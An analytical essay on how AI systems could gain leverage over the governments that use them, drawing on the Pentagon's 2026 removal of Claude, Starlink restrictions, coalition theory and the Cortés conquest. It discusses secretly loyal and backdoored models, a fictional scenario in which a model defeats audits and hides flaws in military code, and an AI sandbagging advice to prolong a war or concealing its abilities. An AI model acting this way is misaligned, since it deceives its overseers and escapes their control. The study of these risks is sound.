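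The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) includes a small example among its undisputed facts. In 2025 Anthropic's model, Claude, refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the commercial version instead of the government one. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve the problem, so the developer could change what the agency got.

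### Whether many copies count as one party

A government might run 1,000 copies of the same model. If one copy refuses to work, the operators can restart it and lose a thousandth of the output, but if every copy refuses at once, the government loses all of the output. In the earlier example, a government with 70 units of power would have 30 without its AI, so its dependence on the AI is 40 units. One copy's refusal could then reduce the government's power by 0.04 units, and a refusal by all the copies could reduce it by 40. A measure of leverage therefore treats copies as one party to the extent that they would withhold their work together.

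Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. They therefore probably have similar goals, and two copies in the same situation might make the same choice without communicating. But copies receive different instructions and information, and some goals could even set them against each other. For example, if each copy's main goal is to keep itself running, one may help the operators delete another.

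Whether different models count as one party matters even more to a government that wants to change suppliers. Suppose it would have 62 units after switching to another company's model. It then depends on its present supplier for only 8 units, though it still depends on AI in general for 40. The present supplier could extract concessions worth up to 8 by threatening to leave. Models from several companies could extract up to 40 if they acted together, but they would have to share goals or strike a deal.

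### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US military's break with Anthropic in 2026 is a rare public example of a government removing an AI its staff had come to rely on. Claude was the first AI model approved to operate on classified military networks, as Reuters reported in Air Force Times. Anthropic received that approval in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, and until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on those networks. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

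Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California later pointed out that invoking the Act would have meant that the company was essential to national security rather than a threat to it.

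Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the eve of the war with Iran, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth signed a formal designation on 3 March. A memorandum of 5 March allowed 180 days to remove the products, which put the deadline at about 1 September.

A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on secure networks, told Scientific American that swapping the model itself was simple. But staff had to disconnect each integration separately, and any replacement needed its own security approvals. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes and miss the different ones its replacement made.

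Many users did not want to switch. According to the Reuters report in Air Force Times, a Pentagon technologist said in March that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows (series of automated tasks). The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping for a settlement. Some people went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, the military's targeting and intelligence platform, because it relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

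The Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's products faster than that. On 10 September Emil Michael, its research and engineering chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. Maven had moved "months ago", and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month, Vincent reported. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using the products, according to the Korean news report *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

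Accounts differ on how late the removal was. 정 puts the delay at about two months from an end-of-August target, but 5 October is only 34 days after 1 September. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) gives a delay of more than a month, which fits the dates better. On 10 September, about a tenth of the work still had to be moved, so the removal finished between nine days and five weeks late. It took about seven months from the formal designation, during a war in which the military was using Claude.

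### Whose leverage it was

Michael's main reasons for the designation concerned Anthropic. He cited its refusal to allow all lawful uses, its ability to alter Claude's guardrails and weights, and an episode in which one of its executives questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. The negotiations were also between people, with Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, emailing each other drafts of contract language for three months.

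Anthropic had less control over the Claude models already in use than Michael's memorandum suggested. On 27 August Judge Lin struck down one of the two designations and found it undisputed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. Anthropic also could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing its limits on use, which existed only in the contract. A deployed model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic must train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

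On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas also wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

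The two courts reached opposite results, but their accounts of the technology are compatible, because the operators controlled the copy they had while the developer controlled later versions. A government that refused every update would keep control of its model, but that model would fall further behind its rivals' models every month. Faster AI progress therefore gives whoever trains the next version a larger share of the power over a faction.

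The government had leverage over Anthropic as well. The company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being designated a threat. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for further review, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case.

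The operators had some power, since users who preferred Claude could slow its removal. Their delay helped Anthropic, although the company had offered to assist with a move to another supplier. A misaligned model could benefit in the same way from people who like working with it, without having to threaten anybody.

Anthropic could not make the Pentagon accept its terms because the Pentagon could use other companies' models. OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks within hours of Trump's order. Lockheed Martin, a large defence contractor, expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). By 31 August the Pentagon had added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to its general AI platform, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent,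 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of any dispute.

A new supplier could still set terms. According to Scientific American, OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, but after a backlash from its staff and the public, it added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted.

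It is unclear how much quality the Pentagon lost. Michael said Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok far faster than both, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to defend the outcome. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. That official attributed part of the gap to restrictions on the government's platform, which could not connect to an email inbox, so the comparison does not isolate the difference between the models.

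The switch also did little to reduce the military's dependence on AI in general. A third official refused to look at any work that staff had not run through AI at least once. If all the available models had similar hidden goals, changing suppliers would end one company's leverage but would barely reduce the danger from misaligned AI.

The removal is a weak test of how a misaligned AI would behave when people tried to replace it. The military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and Kahn said it had no connection to weapons. Even if Claude had tried to resist, it would have had few means of doing so, far fewer than an AI that ran drone factories would have.

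### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine depends on Starlink, the satellite internet network owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. On 14 October 2026, during a dispute between Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukrainian drones began losing their satellite connections at speeds above 160 kilometres per hour. The limit fell to between 60 and 80 the next day and rose again a day later, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk* (Averre, 2026) reported that, for much of October, the restrictions disrupted battlefield communications and made some of Ukraine's best interceptor drones almost useless.

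SpaceX could restrict Ukraine's use of its satellite service overnight, but Anthropic could not restrict the Pentagon's use of its model. Averre explains that a satellite connection, unlike a tank or an artillery shell, is a continuous service, and its owner keeps technical control over where, when and how it works. By analogy, an army that reaches its AI through a company's data centres depends on that company as Ukraine depends on SpaceX, while an army that runs the model on machines the developer cannot reach is closer to the Pentagon's position.

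The speed limits also show how finely the owner of a service can adjust its pressure. Being able to lower a limit on Wednesday and raise it on Friday gives a supplier a much more usable threat than cutting a customer off completely, which it may hesitate to do, especially if the two have a common enemy. Meduza inferred from the changes that Washington did not want to cripple Ukraine's military command immediately.

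It is less certain who applied the pressure. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reported that SpaceX imposed the limits without warning at the White House's request. Meduza also attributes them to the Trump administration, citing sources in the Western press, but says it is unclear how the White House made its decisions. If these reports are right, the US government held the power, even though SpaceX had the technical control. A faction therefore has to consider both what its AI's developer wants and who can give that developer orders. The same administration had less success with Anthropic, which refused its demands and sued.

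Ukraine had no substitute of comparable size. On 27 October two companies, one Ukrainian and one Danish, announced a successful test of the first satellite for an independent Ukrainian network. A SpaceX rocket had carried the satellite into orbit. By December Ukraine was finding ways around the limits, and its NATO allies wanted networks of their own (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026, *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*). The Pentagon could turn to three other American AI companies and left its supplier within seven months, but Ukraine has to build much of its alternative first, while fighting a war.

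### Secret loyalties

Anthropic stated its conditions openly, and Ukraine's commanders noticed at once when their drones lost contact. A developer's power is harder to see if it is hidden in the model's goals. A model has a secret loyalty if it covertly serves a particular person or group while appearing to work normally for everyone else. Gains that appear to be the model's then go to whoever it serves.

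*AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes secret loyalties from two simpler ways to subvert a model. One is a systematic ideological bias, which is fairly easy to detect. The other is a basic backdoor, in which a trigger phrase sets off harmful behaviour that can stay dormant during tests. A secretly loyal model could be more flexible than one with a backdoor, because it could work out what would help its master in a new situation. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports experiments in which auditors who did not know whom a model served failed to find its loyalty, while checks of the training data did better.

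In the earlier war, the AI went from 10 units of power to 40. If it secretly serves its developer's chief executive, those 40 units are in effect the executive's. The government faces an equally powerful competitor either way, but it will look for an AI acting for itself rather than for the executive. It might test the model for strange goals of its own and find none, because the model is serving an ambitious human's goals. Dismissing the executive might not help either, because the model could keep serving them after they lose formal authority over it.

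### A chief executive who takes power

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes such a case in a fictional scenario. Its four main assumptions are that developers can reliably give AI systems the goals they intend, that other people cannot reliably check what those goals are, that one company, called OpenBrain, has a commanding lead, and that its chief executive wants power.

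In the scenario, copies of a model called Agent-3 do most of OpenBrain's research by July 2027. The chief executive fears that the government will take over the company or regulate it out of existence. He has private access to a version of Agent-3 that never refuses a request, and he orders it to make the company's future models loyal to him. Some employees unwittingly help because he tells them he is investigating spies. The next model, Agent-4, appears to follow OpenBrain's published rules but actually serves him.

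The government then creates a committee to oversee the company and removes the executive's special access. He appears to have lost power, since he is now one vote among several. But Agent-4 advises the committee and passes the loyalty on to its successor, Agent-5. With Agent-5's encouragement, the government merges rival American AI projects into OpenBrain to stay ahead of China. Rival executives demand an audit, and Agent-5 defeats the tests. The government dismisses their remaining doubts as envy and considers it unthinkable to give up its most powerful AI during a race with China.

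The military is reluctant to connect Agent-5 to its weapons, so it asks Agent-5 to design simpler AI systems for them. Agent-5 hides flaws in the code, and the Pentagon does not find them. The executive never needs to use these flaws. He becomes an adviser to a friendly president, gradually replaces the other advisers with his own people, and ends up making the real decisions while the president remains president in name.

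The scenario also suggests that copies of a model may not form a single party if their instructions and training differ. Some of the monitors that guard OpenBrain's systems are copies of Agent-3. They do not join the plot just because another version of Agent-3 is planning it, and the plan works only after people switch some of them off.

The AI Futures Project team's guesses for the probability that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming AI itself does not take over. If the chance of an AI takeover is 30%, the overall range is 1.4% to 14%. There are few precedents on which to base these guesses, and the team says that its first two assumptions are in tension. If nobody can tell what goals an AI has, it is hard to see how its developers could be sure of giving it the right ones.

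That tension puts the executive in the same position as the government at war. He is now the faction, and the government and competing companies are his rivals. He accepts an AI's help against them, and the AI gains access, weapons and influence. Its gains are his if it is loyal, but if it only appears loyal, he has removed everyone who might have helped him restrain it. The team points out that an executive using a loyal AI looks nearly identical from the outside to an AI exploiting an executive before turning on him.

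The executive could test the AI by asking it to do something against its own interests, such as accepting a change to its goals. But an AI that still needed him might agree only for the time being, and he would find this out too late, once it no longer needed him. He would have to be unreasonably confident in the AI to go ahead. The team hopes this risk will deter some people, but it is unlikely to deter an executive who is convinced that his company already knows how to give AI the right goals.

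## How the rival's presence and defeat change the balance

When a faction defeats its rival with an AI's help, a contest among three parties becomes one between two. The faction then has more reason to worry about the AI's gains, because it no longer has a rival to compare itself with. But the AI can no longer play two human groups off against each other.

### Relative gains among many parties

Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* is about contests in which "winning is more important than doing well". If two states care only about their lead over each other, no deal can satisfy both, because whatever one adds to its lead, the other loses. If there is a third state, two partners can both gain on it. Snidal concluded that concern with relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more competitors.

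Grieco's formula, which weights the gap between two parties' gains by a sensitivity k, gives a similar result if a state spreads its sensitivity evenly over all the others. Suppose a deal gives a state 20, its partner 30 and everyone else nothing, and k is 4. With only two states, the deal is worth 20 − 4 × 10, or −20, so the state refuses. With three, it has a sensitivity of 2 towards each of the others. The gap with its partner cancels its own gain of 20, but its lead over the bystander adds 40, so the deal is worth 40. With five states the deal is worth 70, and even a state that cared about almost nothing except relative gains would accept such a deal unless its partner gained more than four times as much as it did.

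Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the situation is not a Prisoners' Dilemma to begin with. Suppose two players get 5 each if both cooperate and 2 each if neither does, while a player who cheats alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 1. Neither player gains by cheating on a partner who cooperates. Under Grieco's formula, the lone cheater's payoff rises to 3 + 2k, which exceeds 5 only if k is above 1. In an ordinary Prisoners' Dilemma, a player gains by cheating even if k is zero.

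In the 1993 exchange between Grieco and colleagues, Snidal answered Grieco's objection with an additional proof meant to show that his central result did not depend on the assumptions Grieco disliked. A realist could still doubt that states spread their fear evenly. A government worries about neighbours that can hurt it, and the presence of ten distant islands would hardly reduce its worry about such a neighbour. If the state in the example directs its whole sensitivity of 4 at its partner, the deal is worth −20 no matter how many bystanders there are.

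The type of benefit also matters. CORDIS's *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations*, a summary of an EU-funded research project, points out that Snidal modelled only two states cooperating against outsiders. The researcher claims that Snidal's conclusions fail for public goods, which benefit everyone, when many states are involved. This claim rests on the researcher's own master's dissertation, but the reasoning is easy to follow in the case of an AI. If an AI invents a vaccine that the rival can also use, the government loses ground to the AI without gaining any on the rival. Military help is different because it strengthens the government relative to the rival.

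### Counting gains in percentages

Snidal's result also depends on how states measure gains. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System*, argued that states compare percentage gains, and that new states now appear because old ones break up. Mosher showed that, under these assumptions, relative gains can still inhibit cooperation under many conditions as the number of states grows. This is probably partly because the same gain is a larger percentage for a smaller state. A deal worth 2 units adds 5% to a state with 40 units but 25% to a successor state with 8.

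The choice of measure makes a great difference to the war.

| | Gain in units | Gain in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Government | +20 | +40% |
| Rival | −35 | −87.5% |
| AI | +30 | +300% |

If gains are measured in units, a government equally sensitive to its position against the AI and against the rival should always accept the help. If they are measured in percentages, the government falls 260 points behind the AI and gains only 127.5 on the rival. With both sensitivities equal to k, the help is then worth 40 − 132.5k, so the government should refuse it if k is above about 0.3.

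Percentages are useful when the ratio between two parties decides who would win a fight, or when growth compounds. But they can mislead, because an AI that grew from 0.1 units to 0.4 would also have gained 300% and would still be harmless. A government that counted only percentages would therefore be alarmed by every new tool. If it counted only units, it might overlook a small AI that was growing very fast.

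### The next offer after the victory

In the extended version of Grieco's formula, the AI's wartime help is worth 20 + 55r − 10a to the government, where r and a are the government's sensitivity to the rival and to the AI. If r is 0.5, the government should accept the help unless a exceeds 4.75.

The rival's defeat changes the value of the AI's next offer, though it does not make the wartime bargain a mistake, since the government has already made its gain of 55 on the rival. Suppose the AI now offers to collect the country's taxes, which would give the government 10 more units and the AI 25. The offer is worth 10 − 15a, so the government should refuse if a is above 0.67. If the rival were still standing and gained nothing from the deal, the government's new lead over it would add 10r to the offer's value. With r at 0.5, the limit on a would rise to 1.

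The government is also likely to become more sensitive to the AI once it has nobody else to fear. If its total sensitivity is 3, divided equally between the AI and a surviving rival, the tax offer is worth 2.5. If the rival is gone and the government directs all of its sensitivity at the AI, the same offer is worth −35.

Governments may not adjust this quickly. The AI has just helped them win a war, and officials who spent years watching the rival may have no habit of watching the AI. The formula describes how a government should value the offer given its fears, and those fears may be well out of date.

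### The third party in a quarrel

The German sociologist Georg Simmel described the *tertius gaudens*, the third party who profits from a quarrel between two others, in *Soziologie* (1908). The third party may benefit because the other two are too busy fighting to interfere with it, or because each of them wants its support. It needs little strength of its own, since a small addition to either side decides the contest if the other two are evenly matched. Its advantage disappears when the two make peace and act together.

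In the war, the government starts with 50 units, the rival with 40 and the AI with 10. If the AI joined the rival, the two could only draw with the government. With 11 units, the AI could decide which side won, because any two of the three would then outweigh the third. It would be as useful to a winning pair as the government, which has more than four times its strength.

In *A Theory of Coalitions in the Triad* (1956), the sociologist Theodore Caplow predicted which two of three parties would form an alliance. He assumed that each party wants to control as many of the others as possible, that a stronger party can control a weaker one, and that allies combine their strength. If one party is stronger than the other two combined, no party has a reason to form an alliance. Otherwise, the weakest party becomes valuable as an ally. The middle party would rather ally with the weakest, which it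 can dominate within their alliance, than with the strongest, which would dominate it. Caplow therefore expected the weakest party to be in the winning alliance.

The psychologists W. Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested this theory in *An Experimental Study of Coalitions in the Triad* (1957). Thirty groups of three male students played a board game in which each player had a weight. After every throw of the die, each player moved forward by the number thrown times his weight, so the player with the highest weight was certain to win if nobody formed an alliance. Any two players could combine their weights and agree on how to split a prize of 100 points. Each group played three games with each set of weights, for a total of 90 games per set. The table shows four of the six sets.

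| Weights | Alliances that included the strongest | Alliances of the two weaker players | No alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2 | 25 | 64 | 1 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 29 | 59 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 21 | 7 | 62 |
| 4, 2, 1 | 22 | 8 | 60 |

The results largely fit the theory. Players almost always formed alliances when two of them together could beat the strongest, and usually did not when two could not. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the weakest player belonged to 79 of the 88 alliances.

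An AI with 11 units at the start of the war resembles the weakest player in that game. After the victory, the government has 70 units, the AI 40 and the rival 5, which is closer to the game with weights of 4, 2 and 1. The AI is more than three times as strong, but the rival is no longer worth joining because together they have only 45 units. Players still formed alliances in a third of the games with those weights, though the strongest player could not lose. A victorious government might similarly keep making concessions to an AI whose support it no longer needs.

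Between those two dates, the AI's position depends on whether it builds its factories before the rival starts to lose. If it does, the balance halfway through the war might be 55 units for the government, 35 for the rival and 30 for the AI, so the rival and the AI together would outweigh the government by 10. If the rival collapses early, the AI may never be able to tip the balance.

A board game leaves out much of what makes the real problem hard. The students split the prize at once, so nobody had to trust an ally that was growing stronger. They also knew one another's weights, whereas a government may badly underestimate what its AI can do. The students could join another player with a few words, but a real AI would need a way to reach the rival's machines, and the rival would have to believe that the offer was not a trap.

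### Two suppliers for one AI

The rival's presence also benefits the AI when the AI needs something from people. In Mohseni's Proposition 8, identical groups compete to supply it, and the AI chooses the group that asks for the least. Any group that asks for more than its disagreement payoff loses the deal to one that asks for slightly less, so the groups get only their disagreement payoffs, however badly the AI needs what they supply.

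Suppose electricity is worth 60 units to the AI and supplying it costs either state 20. If the government and the rival compete, the price falls to 20 and the supplier makes no profit. If the rival's power stations are destroyed, the government is the only seller and can charge up to 60. If the government and the AI split the surplus evenly, the AI pays 40.

The government and the rival could get a similar price by agreeing not to undercut each other. Mohseni cites a coalition that jointly controls an input as an example of suppliers who keep their leverage. But two states at war are unlikely to coordinate their electricity prices, so the AI benefits from their conflict much as Simmel described.

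Suppliers are rarely identical. Mohseni shows that if they differ only in their disagreement payoffs, the winner gets at most the second-lowest of these payoffs. A rival that is losing the war has a very low disagreement payoff, so it would accept terms that the government would reject. The best time for the AI to bargain may therefore be shortly before the rival's defeat, when the rival is desperate but its power stations still work.

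Competition between suppliers is worth little to an AI that hardly needs them. If it could run its own power stations, it would give almost nothing in exchange for electricity, whether one state offered it or ten did. The rival would then matter to the AI mainly as another customer for its help.

A government at war will concede more to its AI than Mohseni's model implies. In the model, a group that loses the deal gets its disagreement payoff, but a government that loses its AI to the rival then has to fight both of them. Suppose the government would finish the war with 70 units if the AI helped it, 50 if the AI helped nobody and 20 if the AI helped the rival. It would concede up to 20 units to stop the AI from withdrawing, and up to 50 to stop it from changing sides.

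### When victory strengthens the AI

Once the rival is defeated, the AI can no longer threaten to change sides, and the government usually needs less military work from it. But the government may have lost the people who could replace the AI, and the AI keeps part of what it acquired. The next table combines these effects, using the earlier figures for a government that has retained or dismissed its staff.

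| Situation | Government with the AI | Government if the AI leaves | Most it would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| War, AI able to join the rival | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| War, AI able only to stop work | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Peace, staff retained | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Peace, staff dismissed | 70 | 30 | 40 |

After the rival's defeat, an AI that could have joined it loses leverage whether or not the government has dismissed its staff. The most the AI can demand falls from 50 to 40 if the staff are gone and to 10 if they remain. An AI confined to the government's own data centres, which could never have reached the rival, can demand more than before if the staff are gone (40, up from 20) and less if they remain (10).

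These figures leave out the harm the AI could do with weapons and networks it acquired during the war. If that adds 15 units to what the government would lose in a peacetime break, the most the government would concede rises to 25 if it has kept its staff and 55 if it has dismissed them. An AI that could change sides during the war then has more leverage afterward than it had during the war, but only if the government has dismissed its staff. A confined AI has more leverage after the war in both cases.

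Victory therefore strengthens the AI if its new ability to do harm and any increase in the government's dependence outweigh the loss of its threat to change sides. This is most likely when the AI does civilian as well as military work, keeps assets that are hard to take back, and had no realistic way of joining the rival. It is least likely when the AI was free to change sides during the war and did only military work that other people can still do.

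The rival's value as a counterweight depends on which of the three parties is strongest. Caplow's assumptions imply that the two weaker parties tend to join forces if together they can beat the strongest. If the government is the strongest, its rival is a natural partner for the AI, and defeating the rival makes the government safer. If the AI is the strongest, the rival is a natural partner for the government, so the government would lose its best ally by defeating it.

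Suppose the AI had started the war with 60 units instead of 10, and the war had changed each side's power by the same amount. Before the war, the government and the rival would have had 90 units together, enough to restrain the AI if they cooperated. After it, the government would have 70 and the rival 5, for a total of 75 against the AI's 90. By winning the war, the government would have lost its only chance of outweighing the AI, which was to ally with the rival.

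A government can misjudge which of these situations it is in. It can count the rival's tanks, but a misaligned AI has reasons to conceal its abilities and may keep gaining power after the war ends. If the government expects the AI to overtake it within a few years, the rival's value as a future ally should count against a decisive victory now, even though the rival is still the greater danger.

The two human groups might not cooperate against the AI even if it were stronger than either of them. The rival might fear that the government would turn on it as soon as they had removed the AI, and the government could not credibly promise otherwise. The government has the same commitment problem with the AI. A long and bitter war would make cooperation even less likely, so even before its final defeat, the rival may have lost much of its value as a counterweight to the AI.

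The rival may also be using copies of the same AI. If the copies bargain as a single party, as Mohseni thinks they may, neither government has an independent helper, and the AI gains from the war whoever wins. Defeating the rival's army would not remove the copies from the rival's networks. In the original example, the AI might then effectively own the rival's remaining 5 units, which would give it 45 against the government's 70.

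An AI that understood all this would not always want its ally to win quickly. If its leverage comes mainly from having two sides that want its help, it benefits from a longer war, and it could prolong the fighting by giving slightly worse advice whenever the government came close to victory. If its leverage comes mainly from factories and from people's dependence on its work, it benefits from winning as fast as it can, so its behaviour during the war would look the same as a loyal AI's.

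## Historical helpers that overtook those they helped, and some that did not

Niccolò Machiavelli, a Florentine official, warned rulers against relying on other people's soldiers in *The Prince* (1532). He distinguished mercenaries, whom a ruler hires, from auxiliaries, whom another ruler sends to help. Auxiliaries may be good soldiers, he wrote, but they always harm whoever calls them in: "losing, one is undone, and winning, one is their captive".

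Auxiliaries arrive united and already obey someone else, so they can turn on their host as soon as the war ends. Mercenaries need more time, because their employer has assembled and paid them and has chosen their captain, who cannot immediately gain enough authority to lead them against him. Machiavelli concluded that the main danger with mercenaries is cowardice, while with auxiliaries it is courage. A misaligned AI would resemble mercenaries in that the government houses it and pays for its electricity, but its copies might act together at once, as auxiliaries can.

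Several of Machiavelli's examples concern what helpers do after a victory. A Byzantine emperor brought 10,000 Turks into Greece to fight his neighbours, and they refused to leave when the war ended. Milan hired the captain Francesco Sforza to fight Venice. He defeated the Venetians at Caravaggio in 1448, then allied with them against Milan. Venice was still worth joining because its state had survived the defeat. A helper loses the option of changing sides only when the rival is much weaker than Venice was then.

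Machiavelli also saw that an employer can lose the ability to fight alone. Charles VII of France had built up his own infantry, but his son Louis XI abolished it and hired Swiss soldiers instead. By about 1513, when Machiavelli was writing, the French cavalry had grown so used to fighting beside the Swiss that he thought it could not win without them. Yet France beat the Swiss at Marignano in 1515, partly because it had found another supplier in German infantry, as the Pentagon found another supplier when it replaced Claude.

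He advised rulers to prefer losing with their own soldiers to winning with someone else's, but this makes sense only for a ruler who can survive losing.

### Cortés and Tlaxcala

The Tlaxcalans of central Mexico could not be sure of surviving. Their confederacy of four city-states had long resisted the Mexica, now usually called Aztecs, who ruled an empire from the island city of Tenochtitlan. According to Ocon's *La República de Los Indios* (2024), a Mexica siege in 1517 starved many Tlaxcalans and cut off their salt, and they had to pay tribute. Two years later Hernán Cortés landed on the coast with about 500 Spaniards. In this case the Tlaxcalans were the faction, the Mexica were the rival and the Spaniards were the helper.

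Tlaxcala's council publicly offered Cortés peace while sending an army to drive him off, and planned to blame other peoples if the attack failed. The attack failed, and in September 1519 the council invited him in. He gained food, shelter, local knowledge and between 10,000 and 12,000 experienced soldiers. The Tlaxcalans gained an ally with horses, steel weapons and cannon, and could still call themselves independent. Cortés wrote that he was pleased when they quarrelled with envoys from the Mexica, because the disagreement "seemed favorable to my designs".

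The Spaniards were at their weakest in the summer of 1520, after the Mexica had driven them out of Tenochtitlan with heavy losses and the survivors had retreated to Tlaxcala. The new Mexica ruler, Cuitláhuac, then asked the Tlaxcalans to forget past wrongs and join him in destroying the invaders. He offered them an alliance, along with salt, cloth and gold, according to Vázquez Morales (2020) in *La alianza hispano tlaxcalteca*. Ocon adds that he offered a quarter of the empire's territory.

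Maxixcatzin, one of Tlaxcala's four rulers, argued that the Mexica would break the peace and attack Tlaxcala once the Spaniards were dead. A younger leader, Xicotencatl, wanted to accept the Mexica offer. Maxixcatzin called him a coward and a traitor and shoved him down some steps. The council sent the envoys home.

Maxixcatzin was probably right that the faction and its rival had a commitment problem, but nobody could hold Cortés to his promises after a victory either. The council had generations of experience with the Mexica and less than a year's with the Spaniards, so it unsurprisingly gave more weight to the danger it knew.

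Cortés promised the Tlaxcalans part of everything he conquered, including the neighbouring city of Cholula. The chronicler Diego Muñoz Camargo credited them with the plan to take the provinces subject to the Mexica first, so that nobody could come to Tenochtitlan's aid. He came from Tlaxcala and wrote partly to win it favours from the Spanish king, so he may have exaggerated its role. The plan isolated the Mexica, but it also extended Spanish influence over the peoples with whom Tlaxcala might later have allied against Spain.

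Tenochtitlan fell on 13 August 1521. Cortés made the final assault with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 allied warriors, so Spaniards were little more than 1% of the army. That same year he had Xicotencatl, the alliance's leading opponent, executed. Cortés said it was for desertion, but the sources disagree about the reason. Ocon writes that the Tlaxcalans had no room to manoeuvre because no other power could contest Spanish control.

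The Tlaxcalans could see what might happen to them from the fate of the Purhépecha, a people to the west who had also fought the Mexica. The Purhépecha surrendered in return for autonomy, but a Spanish commander with Tlaxcalan soldiers in his army conquered them anyway in 1530. Tlaxcala did better. The king pledged it autonomy in 1535, and its council kept most of its old functions under a Spanish name. Its people petitioned the crown for centuries to keep their privileges, many of which existed mainly on paper. For example, they were exempt from tribute in theory but paid it every year from 1521.

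The Spaniards clearly overtook Tlaxcala, the faction they had helped. It is much less clear that Tlaxcala would have done better by killing them in 1520. A second expedition, twice the size of Cortés's, had already landed that year, and more would presumably have followed. Tlaxcala would have met those with no claim on Spain's gratitude and with the Mexica still a neighboring enemy.

### Kokotajlo's argument about AI takeover

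In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project, used the conquest to argue that an AI could take over the world without having more power than everyone else combined. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers, and Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about 1,000 when he seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo thought that these men and Cortés had better technology and diplomacy than their opponents, but not vastly better, and that local allies were crucial to them. By analogy, he imagined people with AI advisers defeating people without them, after which the advisers somehow become the real rulers.

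In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from June 2020, he described conquest as a way of persuading people to obey. "Each victory gets you more allies", he said, and they can fight in the next battle. If each victory makes an army 50% larger, ten victories make it about 58 times its original size. The size of its initial advantage then matters less than whether it keeps winning.

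Matthew Barnett, who later wrote in favour of legal rights for AI, objected that disease explains the American conquests far better than technology or strategy. Smallpox and other diseases from Europe killed huge numbers of people who had no immunity. He argued that Africans' immunity kept Europeans from conquering most of Africa until the late 19th century, although many African states were no better armed than the Aztecs or the Incas. Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Afonso's success and that it also killed Cortés's allies. He added that even if it had killed 90% of the defenders, the survivors would still have greatly outnumbered the Spaniards. Barnett replied that a civilisation hardly exists after losing that many people. Kokotajlo at first limited his claim to times of "chaos & disruption", but withdrew the limit after reading three histories of the conquests.

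Smallpox weakened the Tlaxcalans and the Mexica but largely spared the Spaniards, so part of the Spaniards' relative gain did not come from helping the Tlaxcalans. An AI could likewise grow stronger during a war because of progress in chips or training that would have happened anyway, and a faction could not prevent that part of the gain by refusing the AI's help.

Another commenter quoted a military historian who considered the technological gap in the Americas overwhelming. On that view, Cortés is a poor guide to what a slightly superior AI could do.

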